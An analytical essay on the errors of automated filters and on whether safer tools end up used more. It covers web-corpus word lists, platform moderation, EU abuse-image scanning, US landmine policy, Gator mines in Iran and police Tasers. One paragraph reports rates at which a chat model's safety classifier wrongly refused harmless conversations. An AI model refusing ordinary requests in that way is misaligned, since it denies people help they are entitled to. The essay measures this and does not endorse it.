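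When Google researchers built C4, a huge collection of English web text for training language models, they dropped every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces this list, the best-studied keyword list, to a search engine, where it was meant to keep offensive words out of autocomplete suggestions, not to judge whole pages. A false positive in autocomplete hides one suggestion, but in C4 it removed a whole page.

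The study found that only about 31% of the pages the filter excluded were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. The filter removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in white American English. It also removed an unusually high share of pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people. The dialect percentages are approximate because a statistical model guessed each document's dialect, but the gap is far too wide for the model's errors to explain.

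Later collections used other filters. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a version of the OSCAR collection whose builders identified adult pages with a list of about 3.7 million web addresses, of a kind schools use to control internet access. Its maintainer updates the list two or three times a week. An address list doesn't drop a clinic's page because of one word, but it is blunt in another way. It includes sites that host users' own posts, so it also removes the harmless pages on those sites.

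Others, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its Dolma collection, score passages with a small classifier and drop those above a threshold. This can be more precise, but it can also repeat the old bias if the people who labelled the training examples mistook a dialect for abuse.

### What platforms report about their mistakes

When the pandemic sent YouTube's human reviewers home in March 2020, the company let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some removals would be wrong. The alternative was to remove only what its remaining staff could check. YouTube reported removing about 11.4 million videos between April and June, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months. Appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from a quarter to a half, so reinstatements roughly quadrupled.

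Data from the same quarter give two very different estimates of the error rate. Half of the appeals succeeded, but people appealed fewer than 3% of the removals, and the roughly 160,000 reinstated videos were only 1.4% of everything YouTube removed. The true rate was probably between the two. People whose videos broke the rules are less likely to appeal, which makes 50% too high, and many people whose videos were wrongly removed never appeal, which makes 1.4% too low.

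YouTube softened the effect by generally not issuing strikes, which can cost creators their channels, for videos that no person had reviewed. That was sensible, because a wrong removal does less harm when the owner keeps the channel. The comparison with the usual process is a little unfair to YouTube, since that process was not available that spring. YouTube brought back more human review later in the year.

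Meta, by contrast, narrowed its automated moderation in January 2025. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that using automated systems to look for every kind of violation had caused "too many mistakes", as quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta kept automated scanning for illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and began to rely more on users' reports for milder ones.

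Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the estimate behind the decision. One or two in ten of the millions of items the company removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. Later figures look better. Social Media Today quotes Meta as saying that in the third quarter of 2025 more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content.

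The same mistakes make up 0.1% of everything people posted, which came to hundreds of billions of items, and 10% of what Meta removed. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports over 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

If that number falls, most of the drop could come from the narrower scope. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company makes more mistakes when it acts on more content, even if the share of correct decisions stays the same. Likewise, if Meta halves its removals and 85% of them are still correct, it halves both the wrong removals and the correct ones. Users gain when Meta makes fewer mistakes, but they may lose out if it also makes fewer correct removals.

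To judge the change, we also need to know how much harmful material stayed up. Meta estimates this as the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. In early 2025 it said it had cut mistakes in the United States by about half, while this share had hardly changed for most kinds of violation. But the share for violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, which is still small but an increase of roughly 30% to 50%. One quarter of data isn't enough to attribute the rise to the policy, since a single violent news event could have caused it.

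Meta also uses language models to remove posts from the human review queue when the models are confident that nothing is wrong with them. An error there leaves a bad post up instead of taking a good one down. Platforms can therefore use the same classifier to make moderation more or less strict, depending on which action it triggers.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible error rate. Google, for example, files reports twice a year that cover Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube. In November 2024, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* set common templates for these reports. The templates help, but readers still have to check the numerator and denominator of each rate, as YouTube's 1.4% and 50% show. An error rate based on appeals also can't be compared with one based on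 a random sample that staff rechecked.

### Filters on chat models

AI laboratories put classifiers around their chat models to block dangerous requests that the models might otherwise answer. In early 2025 Anthropic published tests of a classifier meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated attempts to trick the model from 86% to 4.4%. It also made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, whereas an earlier version had refused far too many to be practical. In January 2026 Anthropic reported a new version that wrongly refused about 0.05%.

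In a million harmless conversations, those rates mean 3,800 and 500 wrong refusals. Both figures are for a single narrow subject. If a laboratory added ten such filters, each for a different subject, with the 2025 error rate and wrongly refusing different conversations, it would refuse nearly 4% of harmless conversations, even though no filter had become less accurate.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. If 1% of conversations are about biology and chemistry and all of the wrong refusals fall there, an overall rate of 0.38% means that the filter wrongly refuses 38% of the conversations of students and researchers in those fields. An overall rate of 0.05% means that it wrongly refuses 5%. An AI laboratory could let vetted biologists use the model under a higher threshold without loosening the filter for everyone else.

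### What EU law requires of upload filters

The EU's highest court has ruled on filters that can't tell lawful uploads from unlawful ones. Under Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive, a platform is liable for its users' infringing uploads unless it has made its best efforts to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the court to strike the rule down. According to IPPT's *CJEU*, Poland argued that algorithms would decide which uploads were unlawful before anyone had seen them, and so would block lawful content.

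On 26 April 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected Poland's request in Case C-401/19. According to The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022), the court accepted that platforms currently have no valid alternative to automatic recognition tools. But in its press release, the court also recalled that the law rules out measures that block lawful content at upload. A filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content, and could therefore block lawful communications, is incompatible with freedom of expression. The court added that the law can't require platforms to block uploads if they would have to independently assess whether the content was unlawful.

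SCL's *Court of Justice dismisses Polish Government’s action against Article 17* notes that the directive protects users who upload parody or pastiche. A fingerprint can establish that a video contains twenty seconds of a particular film, but not whether those seconds are part of a joke. A platform that wants to comply can set its threshold by how much of the upload matches, blocking near-complete copies automatically and leaving short clips up until a person has looked at them.

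A platform therefore can't defend a filter in this area by showing that the previous one blocked more lawful videos, because the court asked whether a filter distinguishes adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads. The court set no acceptable error rate, though, so a platform that wrongly blocks one upload in 10,000 can't tell from the judgment alone whether that is good enough.

### Scanning messages for known abuse images

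Fingerprint matching works better for images of child sexual abuse than for film clips. Sending abuse images is almost never lawful, whatever the context, so identifying the file is nearly always enough to establish that it is illegal. Email and messaging companies have matched files against lists of known abuse images for over 15 years, most of them with Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

The newer tools here are classifiers that look for unlisted images and for grooming, meaning an adult approaching a child online for sexual purposes. The usual argument for replacement is reversed, because the older tool is narrow and produces few false positives, while the newer one covers more and may err more. Companies also run both together, so the classifier's errors add to the list's.

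The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collected companies' error figures for scanning in the EU.

| Company | Error ratio, 2023 | Error ratio, 2024 | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Files matched to a list that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Removals and account actions that Meta reversed |
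| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags for new images or grooming on which moderators took no action |

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, has a ratio 24 times Google's for 2024, which is roughly the difference one would expect between judging new material and matching known files. Meta's figure is lower than Google's, but it counts only the decisions Meta reversed, so it isn't evidence that Meta's tools are better. Meta acted on 1.5 million items in 2024, and users appealed about 76,900 of them, or 5%. Many wrong decisions can go without an appeal, as happened at Michigan's unemployment agency.

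Tests of PhotoDNA put its false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion. Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 files that its matching flagged in 2024. At one in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan about 500 billion files to get ten false matches by chance. More likely, some files had been listed by mistake, or the reviewers disagreed with whoever had listed them. Google also uses other matching tools, so the test rate may not apply. The quality of a hash list probably matters more than the accuracy of the matching algorithm.

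A filter can correctly identify an abuse image and still lead prosecutors to the wrong person. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people referred to them were innocent. Someone had hijacked their social media accounts to post abuse images. The images may well have been real, in which case a test of the filter would have counted the detections as correct. Thirteen prosecutors handle these cases, and each had well over a thousand to complete in 2025, so every mistaken referral takes time from genuine cases.

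### Looking for images that nobody has listed

The main argument for the wider tools is that lists miss new abuse. In 2023 Yubo suspended 7,720 accounts in the EU for child abuse offences. Two had shared known images, 938 had shared new ones, and 6,780 had solicited or exploited a child. A hash list alone would have caught only the first two. Catching the others is important because a child in a new image may still be living with the abuser, and a moderator who finds grooming early may be able to prevent the abuse.

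Image generators make lists of known images even less useful, because anyone can produce new abuse images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives most companies' reports, recorded 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. But generated images also make wider scanning harder to use well, because police must work out which images show a real child who needs help.

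How often a classifier is right when it flags a new image as abuse depends on how common abuse images are in the material it scans. The Commission cites the charity Thorn, which says its classifier can be set so that 99% of its flags are right, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the classifier catches 80% of abuse images, both figures can be true only where about one image in ten shows abuse. That may be true of a test set, but not of people's email. Microsoft identified about 26,000 abuse items among the 9.6 billion it examined worldwide in 2024, or fewer than three in a million.

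A classifier with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 9.6 million of those 9.6 billion items, compared with the 26,000 abuse items that Microsoft found. If it scanned only suspects' images, and one in a hundred of those showed abuse, about 11% of its flags would be wrong.

About seven in eight of Yubo's flags in 2024 were correct, which suggests that a filter need not overwhelm moderators with false alarms. But Yubo is a small app with many teenagers, where grooming is presumably more common than in ordinary email, and it chose its own threshold. It has not reported how much grooming it missed.

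Cybercrime prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia tested classifiers on material that police had already seized. According to Wilde, the classifiers flagged innocent files 5% to 7% of the time, including pictures of flowers and of a baby in a nappy. Investigators had tuned them to miss as little as possible, which makes sense for searching a suspect's disk, but the same settings would make them useless for scanning everyone's messages.

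Wilde, a researcher at the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues that nobody can establish the error rate of a search for unknown material because, unlike with a hash list, which testers can check against known files, nobody can assemble a representative sample of images that have not been identified. This seems too strong for false positives, which reviewers can count among the images a classifier flags, as Yubo's moderators do. A developer can also train a classifier on images listed up to 2024 and test it on those first listed in 2025.

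Wilde's argument is much stronger for false negatives. Images that police found in 2025 may differ from those that nobody has found, because skilled offenders hide theirs better. Measuring misses directly would require people to read a random sample of the messages that the filter passed. At three abuse items in a million, they would have to read several million private messages to find a handful, which would be a worse intrusion than the scanning. The argument leads to a reasonable proposal that anyone who wants to search for unknown material should first register a plan for measuring the search's accuracy. They could state in the plan that some errors can't be measured, and legislators would at least know what they were approving.

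### The dispute over scanning everyone

More than 500 scientists signed an open letter against mandatory scanning in September 2025. As quoted in TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors*, they argued that even the best detectors produce too many false positives and false negatives to be used on hundreds of millions of people. They also warned that governments could later extend scanning on people's devices to other purposes. Nearly 600 signed another letter before a planned vote this month, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026).

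The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* replied to an earlier letter of this kind. It said that critics had made the same prediction about PhotoDNA, and that "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". Google's and Meta's figures broadly support that for known images. But a classifier that guesses at new images makes mistakes that a comparison with a list does not, so PhotoDNA's record is little evidence of how such a classifier would perform. The centre also asked what basis the scientists had for predicting millions of errors a day, which was a fair question because such a prediction depends on a threshold that nobody had chosen yet.

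Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament and a leading opponent of scanning, cites a much worse figure in *Danger to Democracy*, an error rate of 48% for 2024 from Germany's federal police. This is the share of incoming reports that the police judged not to involve a crime under German law, and software errors are only one possible cause. Another is that American companies report material under American definitions. Sweden likewise told the Commission that not every report it receives describes a crime under Swedish law. The 48% is a good estimate of how much work useless reports cause the police, but not of how often the filters misjudge an image.

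Nobody has measured the benefit well either. The Commission found that thousands of children had been identified and millions of images removed, but it couldn't link convictions to companies' reports. It concluded that the data were insufficient to settle whether scanning is proportionate, but that nothing indicated it wasn't. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second offers little reassurance when the data are this poor.

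### The law in December 2026

EU privacy law generally protects the confidentiality of messages. A temporary exemption let companies voluntarily scan them for child abuse, but it lapsed on 3 April 2026. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations* reports that the head of the EU's police agency expressed grave concern before the lapse. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments, gave final approval to a new exemption on 23 July, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026). Comparing reports from any company that stopped scanning during those sixteen weeks with its reports from the same weeks of 2025 would give the closest thing to a measured baseline.

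The new rules, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, run until 3 April 2028. Under the text in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), a company may report a match with a known file automatically, but a person must confirm a new image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. A search for grooming must rely on objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child. Companies must limit errors as far as possible and correct them without delay.

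The exemption does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. This limit may matter more than any improvement in classifiers. Reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and the American centre partly attributed the global fall in reports to services adopting encryption.

Negotiators have not agreed on permanent rules. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the central dispute as whether companies may voluntarily scan all users or must scan suspects. A sixth round of talks ended in late September without agreement on private chats (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*).

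*Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) uses a leaked German diplomatic cable to describe the positions as of 1 December. At least nine governments want companies to be able to search for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. Parliament wants searches limited to known material and specific users, and approved in advance. The negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. The Irish presidency planned to seek a mandate from the governments' ambassadors on 2 December for the next round of talks on 8 December.

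Parliament's version would miss most of what Yubo found, but it would make few mistakes and search far fewer people. The figures support a middle course better than either side's position. Companies could match known files for everyone and use classifiers only on specific users, with a judge's approval and a person checking each flag. This would still miss a first offender whom nobody suspects.

Companies must publish their first figures under the new regulation within six months of its entry into force, which means by about the end of January 2027. They must report errors separately for each technology they use, whereas their last reports combined all the tools.

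## Estimating whether a better tool will be used more

The forum in the earlier example blocked more lawful items with its classifier than it had with the word list, because it extended the classifier to private messages. This happened even though the classifier made only a quarter as many mistakes on public posts. The forum's owners could have predicted the increase with a short calculation, which also works for mines, benefit checks and police weapons. It tests the premise that each use of the new tool will replace one use of the old.

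### When total harm falls

Suppose that without a new tool an army would lay N ordinary mines a year, and each would harm h civilians on average, so the yearly harm would be N × h. The army then gets a camera mine that does 1/m as much harm per use. It lays k × N camera mines a year and still lays a share r of the ordinary ones.

- The remaining ordinary mines harm r × N × h civilians.
- The camera mines harm k × N × h / m civilians.

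The new total is N × h × (r + k/m). It is lower than the old total only if r + k/m is less than 1.

Suppose m = 10, k = 6 and r = 0.5, and the army would otherwise have laid 1,000 ordinary mines, each with a 2% chance of harming a civilian. Those mines would have harmed 20 people. Instead, the army lays 500 ordinary mines, which harm 10 people, and 6,000 camera mines, which harm 12, for a total of 22. The sum is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so harm rises by 10% even though each camera mine is ten times as safe as an ordinary one.

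Of the 6,000 camera mines, 500 replaced ordinary mines and spared nine people. The other 5,500 expanded the use of mines and harmed eleven people. If the army had made only the 500 replacements, the total number of people harmed would have fallen from 20 to 11.

Rearranging the condition gives the highest k at which harm still doesn't rise, which is m × (1 − r).

| Share of old uses that continue (r) | Highest k if the new tool is 10 times as safe | Highest k if it is 3 times as safe |
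|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column matters because m usually comes from tests, which can understate failures in the field. The M85 bomblet failed about ten times as often in Lebanon as in trials by its maker's customers. The bottom row describes a tool that people use in addition to the old one, without using the old one any less. Such a tool can only add harm, however accurate it is.

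The formula treats every use as equally dangerous, but the added uses are often in different places from the old ones. With m = 10, r = 0.5 and k = 2, the sum is 0.7, well below the break-even value of 1. If the army lays the extra camera mines near villages, where four times as many civilians walk, the sum rises to 1.15. The 0.5 camera mines that replace ordinary ones contribute 0.05, the 1.5 extra camera mines contribute 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, and the remaining ordinary mines contribute 0.5.

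A tool can also be much safer in one respect and no safer in another. For a mine with a timer, m may be 100 after a war, but it is 1 while the mine is live. A buyer should do the calculation separately for each period. For the live period the condition is r + k < 1, so harm rises if the army lays more timed mines than it gives up ordinary ones.

The formula breaks down if N is zero, because there are no old uses for k to multiply. If the old tool would not have been used, every use of the replacement is expanded use, and harm rises from zero however large m is.

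### Why people use a better tool more

The simplest reason a new tool gets used more is that each use costs less. Australia's Robodebt system went from about 20,000 staff investigations a year to about 20,000 letters a week, so at that pace use increased by a factor (k) of 52. Even if the letters had replaced every investigation, each letter would have had to do less than 1/52 of the harm of an investigation to leave people better off. An army whose mines need fewer soldiers to lay and guard them is similarly tempted to use more mines.

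A safer tool also meets less political resistance. Much of the public objection to mines concerns farmers and children who step on them decades after a war. A self-destruct timer removes much of the basis for that objection, which makes it easier for politicians to approve mines in the next war. Wallach feared the camera mine would have the same effect. The resistance may have been limiting other harms that the timer doesn't prevent.

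Officials then loosen the rules, often sensibly, because they wrote the old limits for the old tool. The risk is that they relax a limit unrelated to the improvement. For example, in its January 2020 statement *Landmine Policy*, the Department of Defense was asked whether the new policy distinguished between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The department answered that the policy didn't need to, because all the mines in its operational inventory had safety features. But those features limit how long a mine stays dangerous, while the distinction concerns who sets it off.

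Finally, a better tool can be used on targets that the old one couldn't reach. A classifier lets companies search for abuse images that are not on any list of known images. Aircraft can scatter mines that clear themselves within days, so an army can block a road deep inside enemy territory, where nobody would send soldiers to dig in ordinary mines.

A better tool isn't always used more. The bank's fixed rule already checks every card payment, so a learned model can't check more. There k is 1 and r is 0, and a model that wrongly stops a quarter as many payments does about a quarter of the harm, at least until the bank starts scoring loan applications too. Economists who study fuel-efficient cars generally find that people drive somewhat more but still burn less petrol. If an engine uses half as much fuel per kilometre and its owner drives 20% further, fuel use is 1.2/2, or 0.6, of what it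 was.

### When more use is worth the harm

The formula counts only harm, but the extra uses sometimes do enough good to justify more harm. Suppose 100 flats have old smoke alarms that each give ten false alarms a year, and the landlord replaces them with a model that gives one. The new model is so much less annoying that 1,500 flats now have it. False alarms rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, but 1,400 more households would be warned of a fire. Almost everyone would accept that trade, and the households that put up with the extra false alarms are also the ones the alarms protect.

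That last condition fails for mines. The villagers near the 5,500 extra camera mines carry the risk, while the soldiers behind the minefield, and perhaps the country they defend, get the benefit. This doesn't rule out the mines, because a government may owe its own villagers protection from an invader, but it does mean the army has to show that the extra mines do enough good to justify harming eleven people. The nine people it spared by replacing old mines don't count as part of that good, since it could have spared them without laying any extra mines.

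The added uses therefore need their own baseline, which is usually no tool at all. In practice, the hardest part is getting anyone to separate them from the uses where the new tool replaces the old one. American landmine policy illustrates why.

### American mine policy from 1996 to 2024

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024) reports that in 1996 President Clinton ended American use of persistent anti-personnel mines, which have no self-destruct or self-deactivation feature, except in the Korean demilitarised zone, and that in 2004 the Bush administration promised to give them up there too after 2010. So the United States, by its own policy, renounced the ordinary mine of Kaplan's example everywhere more than fifteen years ago.

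The Obama administration then restricted self-destructing mines as well. It announced in June 2014 (on the last day of a treaty conference in Mozambique, according to Just Security) that it would no longer produce or acquire anti-personnel mines of any type. Later that year it ruled out using them outside the Korean Peninsula and promised to destroy stocks not needed to defend South Korea. A presidential directive put these limits into writing in January 2016.

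President Trump cancelled the directive in January 2020. The White House said its limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage". Defense Secretary Mark Esper set out new rules in the *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020), which let the heads of America's regional military commands approve the use of non-persistent mines anywhere in the world in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances".

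President Biden restored the Korea-only limit on anti-personnel mines on 21 June 2022, when the United States had roughly three million of them. Kimball and Gordaneer report in *Biden Reverts to Obama-Era Landmines Policy* (2022) that officials again promised to destroy all those not needed for South Korea, and also promised not to transfer any. In November and December 2024 his administration sent Ukraine two batches of non-persistent mines, which Abramson reports it called a "limited exception".

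By then the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had counted seven statements of American landmine policy since 1996. A limit in such a policy that is meant to keep k down is likely to change within a few years.

### The two memos compared

Pete Hegseth signed the current memo on 2 December 2025. It became public seventeen days later, when The Washington Post obtained a copy and reported on it in *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. Large parts of the memo (Department of War, 2025) repeat Esper's word for word, so the differences are easy to find.

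| | Limits of June 2022 | Memo of January 2020 | Memo of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines outside Korea | Banned | Allowed if non-persistent | Allowed if non-persistent |
| Limits on location | Korean Peninsula only | None in the policy, but "geographic limitations" in rules of engagement | None in the policy, but "employment limitations" in rules of engagement |
| Use of persistent mines | Banned if anti-personnel | Banned | Banned |
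| Longest time before self-destruction | Not the subject of the limits | 30 days | 30 days |
| Mines to destroy | Anti-personnel mines that Korea doesn't need | Persistent mines in inactive stocks | Only unsafe or inoperable mines |

The last row shows the largest change from 2020. Esper's memo committed the armed forces to keep dismantling the old persistent mines in their inactive stocks. Hegseth's memo drops that commitment, so persistent mines that still work can stay in storage, though the ban on using them remains. The formula's r is officially zero, but it could rise again if a later secretary lifted the ban, because the mines will still exist.

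The smaller edits are mixed evidence. Hegseth left out Esper's line that some mines would destroy themselves in as little as two hours. But he added an explicit duty to give civilians effective advance warning of mines that may affect them, unless circumstances don't permit it, and he extended the limit on transfers to cover landmine technology. Like Esper, he asked the services to look into systems that soldiers can switch on and off remotely, and into alternatives that would endanger civilians less.

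Hegseth ordered a review to recommend a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026. He had already listed terms he expected in the policy, including no geographic limits and approval by the regional commanders. There is no public sign that the review has led to a new policy. On 3 April, a month after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking Hegseth what the current policy was, in *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026). FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group in Washington, treats the December memo as current on a page it updated after March. Hegseth may have signed a new policy without publishing it, given how the December memo came out. Otherwise the interim rules still apply, since he wrote that they would stand until he signed a replacement.

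Much now depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that on 2 March, the day the review was due, Hegseth complained to journalists about "stupid rules of engagement". Although he wasn't talking about mines, a secretary with that view is less likely to use those rules to make up for the geographic limits he removed.

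### What the memo compares the mines with

Hegseth argues that non-persistent mines reduce the risk to civilians "through their self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanisms". These mechanisms reduce the risk only in comparison with mines that lack them, which the United States hasn't been in a position to use for years. In 2020 the Pentagon said that it had no persistent mines in its operational inventory.

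The United States had hardly used the other kind of mine either. Kimball and Gordaneer count one use of anti-personnel mines by American forces between the 1991 Gulf War and 2022, in Afghanistan in 2002, when special forces laid them while waiting for a helicopter. Other accounts include unconfirmed reports of scatterable mines in Afghanistan in 2001 and of Claymores there in 2009 and 2010. A Claymore is a directional charge that a soldier usually fires by hand, which the Ottawa Convention allows. Even counting all of these, N is close to zero.

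FCNL says that American forces used 117,634 anti-personnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, but that total covers all mines. Fewer than 28,000 were anti-personnel mines, and the rest were anti-tank mines. So the last large American use of the mines that the 2022 policy restricted was about a quarter of the size FCNL gives.

Even if it is exactly right, the Pentagon's reliability figure doesn't help with this problem, because it measures danger after a mine's timer runs out, while a policy that allows mines in more places mostly adds danger during the days or weeks before. In 2020 the Pentagon put the chance that an American mine would still be active after its set time at 6 in a million. At that rate, all three million anti-personnel mines in the stockpile would leave about 18 live ones. The dud counts from Kuwait give reason to doubt the figure, and the Stimson Center adds that these mines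 are now nearly 30 years old, with failure rates that nobody knows well.

Hegseth hints at a better defense of the memo when he writes that mines delay an enemy "with reduced manpower requirements and fewer munitions". If a minefield replaces a week of shelling, it should be compared with artillery, and timed mines could well harm fewer civilians. Neither memo gives figures for that. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association also disputes the military premise, telling The Washington Post that the United States faces no threat against which mines are useful on balance. That seems too sweeping, given how Russian minefields slowed Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

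There is also evidence that permission doesn't automatically lead to use. Esper's memo allowed non-persistent mines anywhere for more than two years, and American forces don't appear to have laid any anti-personnel mines in that time. This evidence is weak, because they fought no large ground battle during that period. The Korea-only limit, meanwhile, didn't stop the transfers to Ukraine. A forecast of k for American mines therefore depends less on the wording of the policy than on whether a war makes commanders want them.

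The transfers might even have reduced postwar harm in Ukraine. Its army was already laying mines, so American mines with timers could have replaced some that had none. Whether they did depends on r, and nobody has published how many persistent mines Ukraine would otherwise have laid in the same fields. If it used the American mines in addition to everything it already had, r was 1.

### Gator mines near Shiraz, March 2026

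On 26 March 2026, a month into the American and Israeli war on Iran, Iranian state media published photographs of metal cylinders in a village south of Shiraz. The reports described the cylinders as packages a little larger than tuna cans that were dropped from the air and exploded when people handled them. Dimitri Lascaris, a Canadian lawyer and independent journalist travelling with Iranian government representatives, filmed some and said he had seen four.

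Experts quickly agreed that the photographs showed the BLU-91/B, the anti-tank mine of the Gator system that American aircraft used in 1991. Four munitions specialists identified it for The Washington Post's *Iran images appear to show land mines scattered by U.S. forces*, and three told the open-source research group Bellingcat the same, according to CBS News. According to a specialist's note in the Open Source Munitions Portal (2026), a database of weapon photographs, one mine still had the remains of a square adaptor that only the air-dropped version carries. The United States is the only party to the war known to have the system.

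The photographs alone can't prove who dropped the mines. In *Is The U.S. Dropping Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers?*, Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) point out that Iran could in principle have planted real mines or copies for propaganda, though they think it unlikely that Iran had any. In April, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, released a picture of an F-16 carrying dispensers from a family that can hold these mines. The Open Source Munitions Portal says only that the picture may be connected. Together, the evidence makes American use very likely.

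Reports of casualties are less certain. The Iranian state news agency said at least one person had died and others were injured, while state television and another agency reported several deaths. Witnesses told Lascaris that the mines had killed a 31-year-old father, and he photographed a bloodstain at the site. No independent investigator has published a count.

Central Command declined to comment. The White House press secretary also declined on 30 March, when reporters asked whether Trump had approved the mines, according to the Associated Press' *Leavitt won't comment on reports U.S. landmines have been spotted in Iran* (2026). Human Rights Watch then sent Hegseth thirteen questions, including whether the same dispensers held anti-personnel mines and whether anyone had warned the villagers, and asked for answers by 17 April.

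Shiraz should not be treated as a result of the December memo. The mines in the photographs are anti-vehicle mines, which the 2022 policy would also have allowed, and the limits that Hegseth lifted applied to anti-personnel mines. If anything, his memo puts conditions on such a drop, including warning civilians, recording where the mines fell and clearing them after the fighting. Gator dispensers usually mix both types of mine, but the images show only one, and versions with anti-tank mines alone have at least reached testing. ABC News's list of countries where Landmine Monitor's 2026 report found new use of anti-personnel mines doesn't include the United States.

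The Shiraz case still counts as expanded use. American forces had last scattered anti-tank mines in a war 35 years earlier, and the probable target was new. Iran keeps ballistic missiles in tunnels in the mountains near the village and drives the launchers out to fire. Weeks of bombing hadn't stopped the launches. Altman and colleagues argue that mines at the entrances could disable launchers, close the roads they use and keep away the heavy machines that dig out collapsed tunnels. They add that mines there would endanger far fewer civilians than mines on ordinary roads, because the bases lie inside large guarded perimeters.

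That argument works for mines inside the perimeter, but Bellingcat located at least three in the village of Kafari, about two kilometres from the reported entrance. An average Gator minefield measures 650 by 200 metres, so one centred on the entrance wouldn't reach the village. Either the crew was aiming at something nearer to the village, such as a road, or a dispenser went astray. Either way, the low civilian risk that justified the mission on paper didn't apply where these mines landed.

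The timers also created a danger. A Gator mine destroys itself by exploding, up to 15 days after it lands. Someone who has left it alone, as the authorities advised, can still be nearby when it explodes. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS News that a mine could "spontaneously detonate" beside a person who doesn't know it's there. A mine with a timer is still much better than one that stays live for decades, but the timer moves some of the harm into the first 15 days instead of removing it.

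To judge the mission, we'd need to know what the planners would have done without the mines, which only they know. If they would have done nothing, every injury in Kafari has to be justified by the launches the mines prevented. If they would have dropped more bombs on the same roads, the mines may have spared people.

### Tasers in Chicago

Police adoption of Tasers is a better-documented case of the same kind. Supporters of the Taser, which fires two darts and delivers an electric shock, often present it as a replacement for the gun. In 2010 the Chicago police, who had mostly given Tasers to sergeants, began issuing them to patrol officers. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger, 2018) examines how this change affected the use of other kinds of force.

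Taser use rose sharply, and at first Tasers replaced little other force. After the department retrained its officers, Tasers replaced more of both the more severe and the milder kinds of force. The researchers found no evidence that officers fired their guns less. Officers' injuries fell, while the rate and number of civilian injuries stayed about the same.

The value of r therefore depends on what one counts as the old tool. For guns, r was about 1, which means that Tasers were an addition. For fists, batons and wrestling, r was below 1 after the retraining. Replacing milder force with a Taser has both benefits and drawbacks for the person it is used on, who might otherwise have had a hand on the arm and now gets a shock. Still, the study doesn't support the fear that issuing many more Tasers would injure more civilians overall. Because it follows one city over time, it also can't fully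 separate the effect of Tasers from the effects of other changes in Chicago in those years.

A randomised trial in the City of London had a more worrying result. *The "Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect"* (Barak Ariel and colleagues, 2019) compared police shifts with and without an officer visibly carrying a Taser. Officers on the Taser shifts used force 48% more often, yet they fired a Taser only twice in the year. The extra force was mostly handcuffs and restraint. The most likely explanations are that the weapon made suspects more aggressive or officers more assertive. An estimate of k that counted only Taser discharges would have missed nearly all of the effect.

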